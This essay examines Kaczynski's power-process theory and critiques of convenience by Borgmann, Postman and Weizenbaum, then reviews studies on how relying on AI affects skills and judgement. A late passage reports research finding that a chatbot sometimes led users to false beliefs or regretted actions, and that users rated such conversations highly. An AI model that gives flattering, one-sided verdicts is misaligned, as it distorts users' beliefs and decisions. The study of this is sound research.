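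These arguments would also discredit ordinary kinds of caring. A midwife who does nothing about famine may still care about mothers, and a man who would have loved a different woman had he grown up in another town may still love his wife. People can really care about particular things even if they came to do so through the training they happened to get or the people they happened to meet.

In *Technological Slavery*, a later collection of his letters and essays, Kaczynski pointed out that Einstein, in an autobiography written at 67, described science as a refuge from a world he found cruel and never mentioned improving anyone's life. But Kaczynski also guessed that many field botanists and zoologists work partly out of love for wild plants and animals. Hirohito, who spent decades collecting sea animals, could easily have been one of them.

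Parenthood usually passes the test as a real goal, since many people would feel deprived without children however absorbing their work was. But the result can change over time for the same person. If a woman is content without children and has one mainly to have something to do, the test counts this as a surrogate activity. A year later, no work, however absorbing, would console her for losing the child. The test does not allow for the fact that people can take up a goal for fulfilment and later be unable to bear losing it.

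Chess fails FC's test for a real goal, because few people busy hunting for food would miss it. FC also listed it among the essentially trivial activities that clear-sighted people never take seriously. Yet to explain how technology can help people in many small ways and still leave them worse off, FC described a chess player with a grandmaster looking over his shoulder. One suggested move helps the player, but if the grandmaster suggests every move, the player has no reason to play. The example illustrates well how help can spoil an activity, but it works only if playing the game oneself is worth something, even though the goal is artificial.

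The test gives odder results when other people benefit. FC's examples of surrogate activities include white activists' campaigns for the rights of nonwhite people. Some of the activists might have been content as hunters, so the work was a surrogate activity for them, even though it gained other people a vote they badly wanted. Paragraph 64, however, lists revenge among the goals that can fully satisfy the need. The test can therefore class revenge as a real goal and vaccine research as an artificial one. It measures how much a person would miss a goal, which is a poor guide to whether the goal is worth having.

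Kaczynski's test also biases the comparison by supplying an interesting replacement. Most biologists who have a secure salary and love their research, for example, would not feel deprived because they no longer had to gather their own food. Kaczynski could answer that they would certainly miss the food, but they have food, and he argued that people need the effort of getting it.

### Zoo animals and helpless dogs

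Kaczynski presented the power process as common sense about human nature, with few references. Fleming traced most of Kaczynski's critique of technology to Ellul, and the ideas of the power process and surrogate activities to the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. Kaczynski appears to have taken the idea of *oversocialization* from the French biologist René Dubos. The term means training people so thoroughly in society's rules that they feel guilty about ordinary impulses.

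Morris compared city dwellers to captive animals in *The Human Zoo* (1969). An animal in a zoo no longer has to find food or avoid predators, so it invents things to do, and Morris thought people in cities do the same. A note in the manifesto likewise says that some symptoms of a disrupted power process resemble those of caged animals. But Morris was much more cheerful about these invented activities. He admired the playfulness of adults who paint, explore and do research, and wanted cities to give it more room.

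Seligman contributed the idea that people need control. *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, his 1967 paper with Steven Maier, reported an experiment on 24 dogs. Eight of the dogs received electric shocks that they could stop by pressing a panel. Another eight received similar shocks that they could not stop, and the rest received none. A day later the researchers put each dog in a box where it could escape shocks by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had lacked control failed to escape on at least nine trials out of ten. Seligman and Maier called this *learned helplessness*. They thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference, and Seligman later proposed that people become depressed in a similar way.

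In *Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski admitted that he had misreported some of Seligman's experiments with pigeons and rats because he had relied on memory. He still thought Seligman's theory was practically identical to his own once he had added two conditions, that people must control something important and that doing so must take serious effort. Seligman, however, wrote in 1992 that mass production had given large numbers of people more control over their lives, and he blamed rising depression mainly on the loss of attachment to anything larger than oneself. Kaczynski found this implausible and replied that modern people control only trivial things, and control even those too easily.

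Seligman and Maier have since reversed their explanation of the original result. In *From helplessness to controllability*, Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) draw on research into brain circuits to explain passivity as the default reaction to long distress, rather than something animals learn. Prolonged exposure to something unpleasant strongly activates brainstem cells that release serotonin, and this is enough to make an animal passive. Being able to control the event activates circuits in the prefrontal cortex that dampen this response and prevent the passivity.

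Despite this change, *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, 2025) still connects a repeated sense of lacking control with depression. That fits Kaczynski's complaint about threats that people can do nothing about, but it doesn't support his complaint about ease. The eight dogs that received no shocks had nothing to control and no effort to make, and they escaped normally the next day. The experiment didn't test a lifetime of comfort, but nothing in it suggests that comfort does damage.

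### Moen's objections and a reply

Even if the psychology were right, Kaczynski would still have to show that industrial life is worse overall. Moen argues in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that Kaczynski reached that conclusion by relying on values he never defended. Kaczynski counted the harms of technology and almost none of its benefits, although average life expectancy at birth has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. Moen suspects that this was more than an oversight and that such benefits hardly matter by Kaczynski's standards.

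Moen's best evidence of a double standard is FC's treatment of disease. FC granted that people in pre-industrial societies were powerless against disease, but said that they could accept it stoically, as part of the nature of things and nobody's fault. Moen asks why modern people could not be equally stoic about their own troubles. He finds the same double standard in Kaczynski's concern about power station failures but not droughts, and about domination by bureaucracies but not by tribes. An even starker example appears in *Technological Slavery*, where Kaczynski cited a report that Mbuti mothers in central Africa had difficulty remembering how many of their children had died. He took this to suggest that losing a child was less than devastating for them, but a mother might lose count and still have grieved for each child.

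Moen also claims that Kaczynski dismissed the freedom to leave society and live in the wild because society had granted it. But Moen misreads the manifesto by joining a sentence from paragraph 73 to a passage from paragraph 76 and inserting words that make the second passage refer to moving into the wild. In that passage, FC was answering people who want society to provide opportunities for the power process. FC's objection to the freedom to leave was that very little wild country remains. Moen's broader point still holds. If an opportunity is worthless because someone provided it, no reform could count as an improvement, and Kaczynski gave no argument for such a demanding standard.

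A defender could reply that Kaczynski treats disease and power stations differently because people feel differently about them. People mind a danger more when someone else has imposed it. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that the public accepts risks about a thousand times greater when it takes them voluntarily. On this reading, Kaczynski was claiming that industry increases misery, which nearly everyone agrees is bad, so his argument would need only ordinary values and good evidence.

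The reply is partly right, but people without modern medicine did not always think of disease as nobody's fault. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937) that the Azande of central Africa routinely blamed illness and death on the witchcraft of people they knew. Paragraph 86 of the manifesto also rules out a purely psychological reading. FC said there that it would oppose industrial society even if most people in it were well satisfied, partly because FC considered it demeaning to meet one's need for the power process through surrogate activities.

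This is a claim about dignity, so satisfaction surveys cannot refute it. It is worth taking seriously. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that people in lasting deprivation often learn to want little, so their contentment does not show that they live well. But a defender who uses Sen's argument to discount the satisfaction of office workers must also discount that of hunters, and Kaczynski relied on the contentment of pre-industrial people when he compared them with modern ones. He also needed to explain why a life of chess or chemistry is demeaning, and he never did. The claim about dignity therefore remains unsupported, and the claims about psychology have to be tested against the evidence.

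### What psychologists have found about effort and autonomy

The closest thing to the power process in academic psychology is *self-determination theory*, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onward. It holds that everyone needs autonomy, competence (feeling effective at what one does) and close relationships. *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (Chen et al., 2015) tested this on 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Those who felt more autonomous and competent reported higher well-being, even if they said they had little desire for more of either.

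This supports much of Kaczynski's first premise and goes further than he did, since he thought that some docile people need little autonomy. However, the study relied on questionnaires, and cheerful people may give high ratings to everything. The theory also defines autonomy more loosely than Kaczynski did. A nurse in a hospital with 5,000 staff who follows a procedure because she agrees with it is autonomous by Deci and Ryan's definition but mostly obeying by Kaczynski's.

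Research in the same tradition counts against Kaczynski's view that artificial goals satisfy people less than external ones. In a 1971 experiment by Deci, students worked on a block puzzle over three sessions. He paid some of them for each solution in the second session only. In the third, he left the room for eight minutes and watched what they did. The students he had paid tended to spend less of that time on the puzzle than before. In 1999, Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined the results of 128 experiments and found that when people expect a tangible reward for doing something interesting, they usually become less willing to do it for its own sake. Kaczynski could fairly reply that pay from an experimenter is a form of control, which is roughly how Deci explained the result. But that would mean autonomy matters more than whether the goal is real, and FC admitted that people generally have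 a great deal of autonomy in their surrogate activities.

People do seem to value things more when they have put effort into them. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Norton, Mochon and Ariely had some people assemble a plain cardboard storage box and gave others the same box ready-made. The builders offered 78 cents on average to keep theirs, while the others offered 48 cents. In another experiment, the researchers stopped some builders before the last steps, and these people offered much less than those who had finished. Completing the work mattered, which matches Kaczynski's sequence of goal, effort and attainment. However, the goal in the box experiment was minor, and the researchers had chosen it for the participants.

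### Work and the loss of work

Kaczynski's fourth premise assumes that survival took hard work in the past and takes only easy work now. Lagarde's master's thesis in philosophy (2022) describes Kaczynski's disagreement with the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who estimated in 1972 that hunter-gatherers spent three to five hours a day getting food. Kaczynski objected that Sahlins had left out the time spent cracking nuts, skinning game and gathering firewood. Drawing mostly on his own experience in the wild, he thought raising a family off the land would take at least forty hours a week.

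Survival took less effort than the power process seems to require if Sahlins was right, and about as many hours as a full-time job does now if Kaczynski was right. Neither figure shows that industry has reduced the effort, so Kaczynski has to argue that modern work is duller and less free. Some of it certainly is. But Lagarde also cites the anthropologist Nurit Bird-David, who found that Mbuti hunts were so leisurely that infants and old people came along, and there was time for snacks and flirting. These hunts sound enjoyable, but they were hardly the serious struggle that Kaczynski thought people needed.

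Modern jobs also require more than obedience. For *Optimal Experience in Work and Leisure* (1989), Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre gave 78 American workers pagers that went off at random times for a week. At each signal, the workers noted how challenging their activity was and how much skill they were using. Both were above the person's own average about half the time at work, but less than a fifth of the time in leisure. The workers reported feeling better when both were above average, although they wished they were doing something else more often at work than in leisure. This is good evidence that effort improves experience, and it comes from ordinary employees, who Kaczynski claims seldom have to exert themselves.

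People who lose such jobs often suffer badly. The classic study is *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel. After a textile mill closed in an Austrian village of 478 families, about three-quarters of them had no one in work. The researchers read household records and diaries, and timed people walking down the main street. The unemployed men did less and less with their free time. Between 1929 and 1931 loans from the workers' library fell by almost half, although the library had stopped charging for them. Most men stopped at least twice on their way down the street, while most women, who still had households to run, kept walking.

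The village is ambiguous evidence that people need the power process. The men missed their jobs in a mill, the sort of employment that FC dismissed. They were also extremely poor, so the study cannot separate the loss of purpose from the loss of money. Families whom the researchers described as unbroken had about 34 schillings a month per adult or equivalent, while those described as apathetic had 19.

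Later researchers have tried to separate the effect of work from the effect of income. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998), in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, followed the same German men over several years and found that becoming unemployed lowered their life satisfaction far more than the drop in income could explain. Hussam and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, provide stronger evidence because they assigned work randomly. In a field experiment, they divided 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh into three groups. They gave one group a simple surveying job, paid another the same money without work, and gave the third neither. The job improved mental well-being substantially more than the cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay.

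This strongly supports the claim that people need more than income. It also contradicts Kaczynski's seventh premise, because the job helped people even though researchers from outside the camps designed it, gave it to people with few other options and told them what to do.

It is less clear that effort was what helped, because a job also brings company, a routine and other people's respect. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) looked at Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. Their life satisfaction rose once they could call themselves retired and nobody expected them to have a job, even though they still had no work. *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (Kamerāde and colleagues, 2019) used British survey data on more than 70,000 people and found that as little as one day of paid work a week was associated with the full benefit to mental health.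 If people needed to strive for most of their waking hours, one day should not have been enough.

Lottery winners come close to Kaczynski's man who gets whatever he wishes for. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish players between 5 and 22 years after the draw, and compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won less. The big winners were more satisfied with their lives, with no sign that the effect faded. Their day-to-day happiness and mental health improved less, if at all, but there was no sign that they fell into despair. Most winners of such prizes keep working, so the study does not show what happens to people who stop making an effort, but it does suggest that most people find reasons to carry on when their survival no longer depends on work.

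### Rich countries, poor countries and small societies

FC claimed that boredom, depression and similar problems exist on a massive scale in industrial society and were far less common before it. In *Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski called happiness too vague to deal with objectively and preferred to look for anxiety, stress, depression or dissatisfaction. He also quoted Seligman as saying that depression had increased tenfold in two generations. Such estimates depended heavily on asking people of different ages whether they had ever been depressed, and older people forget many past episodes. *Challenging the Myth of an "Epidemic" of Common Mental Disorders* (Baxter et al., 2014) examined surveys from around the world and found no evidence that anxiety disorders or major depression had become more common between 1990 and 2010, a period of rapid industrialisation in much of Asia.

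People in rich countries also report better lives on average. Gallup asks people in more than 140 countries to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. In the *World Happiness Report 2025*, Finns averaged 7.7 and Afghans 1.4. War and repression explain much of Afghanistan's score, but richer countries score higher across the whole range. Kaczynski could object that today's poor are the wrong people to compare because they have neither a hunter's independence nor an office worker's comfort.

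Galbraith and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *High Life Satisfaction Reported among Small-Scale Societies with Limited Incomes*. They interviewed 2,966 people in 19 Indigenous and local communities, most of which had cash incomes below $1,000 per person per year. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, about the level of a typical rich country. Community averages ranged from 5.1 to 8.6, and four were above 8. So Kaczynski was right that people can live well with very little industry, and the result is evidence against the assumption that pre-industrial life was simply miserable. But the wide range shows that living close to the land does not guarantee satisfaction, and the average does not suggest that industrial life has left people much worse off.

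Surveys of this kind also leave out everyone who died young. Gurven and Kaplan (2007), in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*, estimated that about 57% of children in hunter-gatherer societies lived to 15, compared with more than 99% in rich countries today. Adult hunter-gatherers may be as content as adults in rich countries, but far more of the children in their societies died, and Kaczynski's comparison gave that almost no weight.

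The best evidence for Kaczynski's claim comes from *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations* (2014), in which Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener used Gallup data from 132 countries. People in poorer countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning, even though they were less satisfied with their lives. Kaczynski would have predicted that people with more comfort would have less purpose. But Oishi and Diener found that religion accounted for much of the difference, since people in poor countries are more religious. Kaczynski could answer that industrial society weakened religion in the first place. If so, technology reduced people's sense of purpose by changing what they believed, and making them work harder for their food would not restore it.

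## Convenience, expertise and the surrender of judgement

A critic can distrust convenience without sharing Kaczynski's belief that people need to struggle. Several writers argued that convenient tools change what their users can do and whom they believe, even when everyone adopts the tools gladly.

### The stove and the thermostat

Borgmann (1984), in *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, began with how people in Montana had kept warm a century earlier. Somebody had to fell trees, split logs, stack the wood and light a fire every morning. The stove left some rooms cold and could burn the house down, but it also gave the family a place to gather and each member a job. In his example, the father chopped the logs, the mother lit the stove and the children kept it filled. Central heating supplies warmth without the work and danger, but it doesn't give the family a place to gather or jobs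 to share.

Borgmann called the stove a *thing* and the heating plant a *device*. Using a thing requires skill and the company of other people. A device delivers a single good, which he called its *commodity*, and hides the machinery that produces it. Engineers can replace that machinery completely, as they did when watches changed from springs to quartz, and owners hardly mind because the watch still tells the time. Philosophers call this pattern the *device paradigm*.

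Borgmann expected the reply that people could learn how their devices work. He thought this would help little, since nobody can repair a microchip by hand or learn anything about its makers by studying it. He contrasted the microchip with the work of an English wheelwright's shop, which its last owner, George Sturt, described in 1923. Sturt's men shaped each cart to suit the soil of a particular farm and the slope of a particular hill, sometimes to a sixteenth of an inch. After machines arrived, Sturt found that the results were more certain but the work interested the men less.

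The children who filled the firebox had a small purpose, because the house stayed warm only if they did. The thermostat removes that purpose but frees an hour for something they may care about more. Borgmann recognised such gains. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)*, he distinguished bad burdens, such as dying of cholera, from good ones, such as cooking a meal to share with friends. He thought technology had mostly removed bad burdens until about 1950 and had since turned to removing good ones.

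Borgmann's remedy was *focal practices* (*focus* is Latin for hearth), activities that take skill and attention, connect people with each other and their surroundings, and give a life its centre. Running, making music, worship and family dinners can all qualify, including the tedious parts. Most of them would fail Kaczynski's test for a real goal, since someone who had to spend their time finding food would probably not miss jogging much. But a focal practice can be worth doing without being necessary for survival, so people can keep their central heating and still cook dinner together. Borgmann rejected technological determinism and wanted public money for things like sports fields and jazz festivals, though he admitted that such proposals could look like "pretty weak tea".

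Critics have accused Borgmann of nostalgia, and the stove is a good test of the charge. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan pointed out in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that the cast-iron stove was a labour-saving device. It burned less wood than an open fireplace, so men had less to cut, while women cooked more elaborate meals on it. An earlier generation could have made the same complaint about the stove that Borgmann made about the furnace.

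The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more basic objection from the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who argued that Borgmann confused the effort a task takes with the meaning people find in it. A CD player removes the effort of producing music, but a listener can still be completely absorbed. This seems right, and it leaves Borgmann with a narrower claim about habits. Families who relied on a stove had to spend winter evenings in one room, but with radiators they have to choose to. Some will, though we would need evidence to know how many.

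### Postman's three kinds of culture

Postman (1992), in *Technopoly*, was more concerned with belief than with households. He sorted cultures into three kinds:

- In a *tool-using culture*, people use tools to solve practical problems or to serve their religion, art and politics, and their shared beliefs limit what the tools may do.
- In a *technocracy*, invention becomes an aim in itself and competes with tradition, but both survive, as in nineteenth-century America.
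- In a *technopoly*, the culture takes its aims and its authority from technology, and the alternatives come to seem irrelevant.

Postman dated the beginning of American technopoly to about 1911, when Frederick Taylor published *The Principles of Scientific Management*. Taylor had studied factory work, but Postman thought his assumptions spread everywhere. These included the beliefs that efficiency is the main goal of thought as well as labour, and that technical calculation is always better than human judgement.

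Postman oversimplifies the earlier cultures. He cites Pope Innocent II's ban on using crossbows against Christians as an example of belief restraining a weapon, but Christian armies went on using them, and a crossbow bolt killed Richard I of England in 1199. He also exaggerates technopoly. Religion had hardly become invisible as a source of authority in 1992, when more than half of Americans told Gallup that it was very important in their lives.

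The more useful part of the book is about information. Postman asked readers to imagine turning over the cards of a new pack. After the ace to the nine of spades, they expect the ten and would be surprised by a three of diamonds. In a shuffled pack, no card is surprising. A shared story, such as the Bible, Marxism or faith in progress, gives information an order like the new pack's by telling people which facts matter and which to doubt. Courts and schools also filter out information, for instance through rules of evidence. Without such filters, he argued, more information gives people no more direction.

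Postman illustrated this with a prank. He would tell colleagues about an invented study, such as one showing that eating three chocolate eclairs a day helps people lose weight, and about two-thirds believed him or did not wholly disbelieve him. The prank may show only that people trust a colleague who keeps a straight face. It also had no comparison group of people with a firm shared story, who might have been just as easy to fool about other things. People who believed in witchcraft, for example, had a very orderly view of the world. A shared story gives people direction whether or not it is true, and Postman, who disliked fundamentalism of every kind, never explained how a free society could agree on a new story.

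He was right that facts alone do not supply aims, just as nobody can decide where to go from a railway timetable alone. He also thought that practical questions about a new tool distract people from how it changes what they mean by words like "knowledge". In *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), published in The New Atlantis, the American Enterprise Institute's Council on AI Ethics similarly argues that most committees on AI discuss jobs, bias and safety but neglect human meaning and purpose.

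### Medicine, tests and opinion polls

Postman's most detailed case was medicine. Before the French physician René Laënnec invented the stethoscope in 1816, doctors relied mainly on what patients told them and on what they could see. The stethoscope let them listen to the body, and some objected that doctors would stop listening to the patient. X-rays and laboratory tests followed, and specialists read the results without ever meeting the patient. Postman argued that doctors tended to lose the skills of each stage as they moved to the next. One doctor told him that about six in ten of the CAT scans he ordered were unnecessary, and that he ordered them to protect himself against lawsuits. Patients and courts had come to treat use of the machine as the mark of competence, although nobody had forced him to use it.

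Yet Postman's evidence that American surgeons operated too often came from surveys and statistics, the kind of technique he distrusted. He could also have used more such evidence. He wrote that an operation to clear the arteries of the neck was riskier than the strokes it was meant to prevent, but the North American Symptomatic Carotid Endarterectomy Trial had reported otherwise in 1991 for 659 patients with severe narrowing who had already had warning signs. Within two years, 26% of those treated with drugs alone had a stroke on the affected side, compared with 9% of those who also had surgery. Patients with milder narrowing gained much less. These figures were a better guide to which patients to operate on than any doctor's experience could have been.

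Postman traced the marking of students' papers to William Farish, a Cambridge tutor, in 1792. He thought that attaching a number to a quality such as intelligence leads people to believe that it is a single thing in the head and that everyone can be ranked on it. Winner used the college entrance test to show what pupils stop practising when a machine does the marking. Postman added that people forget that somebody chose what to measure.

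Postman had watched the same thing happen with polls. A group of congressmen met for two days to discuss the country's future, and eight of their ten consultants were pollsters. The congressmen soon set aside their own experience in favour of the trends. Postman objected that answers depend on how a question is worded, that pollsters seldom ask what people know about the subject, and that they treat opinions as fixed when people form them by arguing. Politicians who follow polls can also blame the public for decisions they were elected to make themselves.

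Pollsters can fix part of this problem. The political scientist James Fishkin designed *deliberative polls*, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings and discusses them before answering. In 2019 he and his colleagues brought 523 American voters to a hotel near Dallas to do this over a long weekend. The method deals with ignorance and snap answers, but politicians can still use the result to avoid making their own judgement.

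He thought computers made it easier for people to hide from responsibility. As a university administrator, he noticed how readily people accepted any explanation that began "The computer shows". He borrowed the term *agentic shift* from the psychologist Stanley Milgram for the way people pass responsibility for an outcome to something more abstract than themselves. An official who does this still signs the letter announcing a decision but no longer thinks of the decision as her own.

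The computer is often right, which is a difficulty for Postman. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies comparing experts' predictions with a formula's, on questions such as who would recover or reoffend. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did clearly better in only a small minority of studies. Someone who wants people to keep making such decisions therefore needs a reason other than accuracy.

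### Weizenbaum's limits on what computers should decide

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had offered such a reason in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him build it but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. He was appalled when some psychiatrists proposed automated therapy.

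Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which depends on values a person acquires by living a human life. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum replied that this was the wrong question, because a computer might reach correct verdicts but would do so on a basis that no one should accept. He wanted to keep computers out of any role that calls for respect, understanding and love between people. He also opposed using them where the effects would be irreversible and hard to foresee, unless they met a real need that nothing else could meet.

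McCarthy's review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and grouped him with Mumford, Roszak and Ellul. The two men disagreed about whether a person is owed only a good result or also a certain kind of treatment. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested a therapy chatbot on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After four weeks, those who used it had improved more than those on a waiting list. This result is consistent with Weizenbaum's argument, which never depended on the machine failing. But a patient whose only alternative is a waiting list may reasonably prefer help without understanding to no help at all.

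Weizenbaum's position is stronger for judges, because a defendant cannot decline a sentence the way a patient can close a chatbot. A defendant can reasonably want to be sentenced by someone who knows what losing five years would be like and who has to answer for imposing it. Weizenbaum also wrote that people should not give computers tasks demanding wisdom because nobody *yet* knew how to make computers wise. That part of his case would no longer hold if somebody learned how.

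### When handing over a task weakens judgement

People have always handed over tasks to tools and specialists, and have usually benefited. Postman opened his book with the oldest version of the complaint, from Plato's *Phaedrus*. King Thamus warns the god who invented writing that it will ruin people's memories and make them seem wise when they are not. Postman agreed with the king about memory but thought he was wrong to see only the harm, and writing does give readers access to far more knowledge than anyone could remember.

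The pocket calculator caused similar alarm. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that pupils who used them generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was the fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils who were still learning the basics.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, give three reasons why AI may differ from tools such as the calculator. A calculator replaces one skill and leaves the user's judgement alone, while AI can replace that judgement. Companies often design AI products to keep people using them. A personalised system also learns more about its users with every exchange, while they practise less.

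The first reason is the strongest, because someone who gives up long division still has to decide what to divide, while a chatbot will make that decision too. The second depends on how a company earns its money, since a heavy user on a flat monthly subscription costs more to serve but pays no more. The third combines two separate things, what users forget and what the software records about them. A driver who follows a navigation app forgets the streets whether or not the app stores data about the driver.

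Handing over a task weakens judgement when the skill fades with disuse and the person needed that skill to notice mistakes. Someone who has forgotten their French, for example, cannot tell whether a program has translated a contract correctly, whereas even a person who has never scrubbed a shirt can see whether a washing machine got it clean. The danger is smaller if somebody else checks the results, as laboratories do when they run samples with known values through their machines.

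Suppose a doctor working alone finds 80 of every 100 growths in the bowel and a program finds 90. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 10% of 20%, or 2 in 100. Now suppose the doctor comes to rely on the program and can find only 50 alone. Together they miss 5 in 100, still far fewer than the 20 she used to miss alone, but she misses 50 when the program is unavailable. So patients can be safer on most days than before the program arrived, even though their doctor has become less skilled.

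Mistakes are usually related, however, because people defer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read breast scans alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced classified only 20% correctly when it was wrong. These radiologists still had their skills but did not use them.

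Margondai and colleagues accept that people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, but argue that an emergency leaves no time for relearning. They cite a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, who put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off the automation. The pilots still flew fairly well by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what to do next. A button for taking back control is therefore of little use to someone who has not practised.

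### Doctors, essay writers and programmers

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of loss in practising doctors. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced a program that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the program, some in the three months before it was introduced and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

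The drop is worrying, but the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random. The centres also carried out far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795, so the doctors may have been hurried. In the examinations where doctors did use the program, they found adenomas in 25.3%, which is also lower than before it arrived and suggests that something besides lost skill was involved. Randomised trials have usually found that such programs help. Hassan and colleagues (2023) combined 21 of them and found a rate of 44% with the program and 36% without. Busier clinics or a different mix of patients could have lowered both of the later Polish figures.

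*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) received even more attention. The researchers asked 54 people, mostly students in the Boston area, to write short essays in three sessions while wearing caps that recorded their brain activity. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one wrote unaided. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. In a fourth session, 18 people returned and switched methods, and those who had used ChatGPT still showed weaker connections when they wrote unaided. The researchers called this *cognitive debt*.

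Stankovic and colleagues, in a published comment, criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reporting of results. Other critics noted that in the fourth session the ChatGPT group was writing unaided for the first time, while the unaided group had already practised it three times. The failure to quote is also less alarming than it sounds, because people who paste in a paragraph never wrote it and so have not forgotten how to write it. The study shows convincingly that people do less thinking while a chatbot writes for them, but not that they think less well afterwards.

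Randomised experiments on learning provide clearer evidence. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 mostly junior programmers a task with an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and had not completed the task significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work. But those in the AI group who asked for explanations or used the assistant only for questions about concepts scored well.

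In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar split among nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish secondary school. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems than pupils with only their books, but did 17% worse in an exam without it. Pupils who used a version that gave hints without giving the answers did 127% better than the book group in practice and about as well in the exam.

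Some trials have found that people learn more with AI. In *Learning Not Cheating* (2025), Lira and colleagues had more than 2,000 adults practise writing cover letters. Those who practised with an AI tool put in less effort but then wrote better letters without it, and they were still ahead a day later. In a further experiment, people who only read an AI's example improved about as much, which suggests that a good example taught them more than struggling alone. In November 2025 Google and the education company Eedi reported a trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. Pupils tutored online by an AI, with a person approving its messages, solved the first problem on the next topic 66% of the time, compared with 61% for those with a human tutor.

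These results are reasonably consistent. People learned less when the AI did the part of the task they were supposed to be learning, and as much or more when it explained, hinted or showed them how. The cover-letter writers learned more with less effort, which is good evidence against the idea that ease itself is the problem. How much people learn therefore depends on how the AI is designed and on what the user wants, and pupils who want their homework finished will prefer a chatbot that gives answers.

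### Advice that people like and later regret

Letting a machine decide what to believe or want is more serious for individual self-direction than losing a skill. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, January 2026) looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, used an AI model to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them. They looked for three kinds of harm: a user coming to believe something false, adopting a value judgement that was not really their own, or acting against their own values.

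Researchers found a severe risk of false beliefs in about 1 Claude conversation in 1,300, of distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and of distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Milder forms were much more common, at roughly 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. In typical severe cases, users sought help with personal matters. They asked whether a partner was manipulating them and accepted a confident verdict based on one side of the story, or they sent a message exactly as Claude had written it. Some later said that the message had not sounded like them and that they regretted sending it.

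Severe cases are rare, but even a rate of 1 in 6,000 comes to about 250 conversations in this sample, and people have vastly more conversations with chatbots than the sample contains. Users tended to rate risky conversations more highly than ordinary ones. They tended to rate them lower when they appeared to have acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its judgements, but users who seemed to have taken on false beliefs still rated them highly. A company that trained its chatbot on users' immediate approval could therefore make the problem worse. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why.

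The study measured only the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what somebody did next. It also did not compare chatbots with the alternatives. A friend who hears one side of a quarrel often gives a confident verdict too, and some people write to a chatbot because they have no such friend. However, a chatbot gives the same kind of advice to millions of people.

### What a few months cannot show

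Most of these experiments lasted between an hour and a few months, but critics like Postman were writing about changes over generations. A quiz on the same afternoon cannot show whether programmers catch up within a year, as people often do when they return to a skill, or whether they put the time they saved into learning something more useful. The systems also change faster than the research. The Turkish pupils used a 2023 model, and findings about how often people should distrust a chatbot may be out of date by the time they are read.

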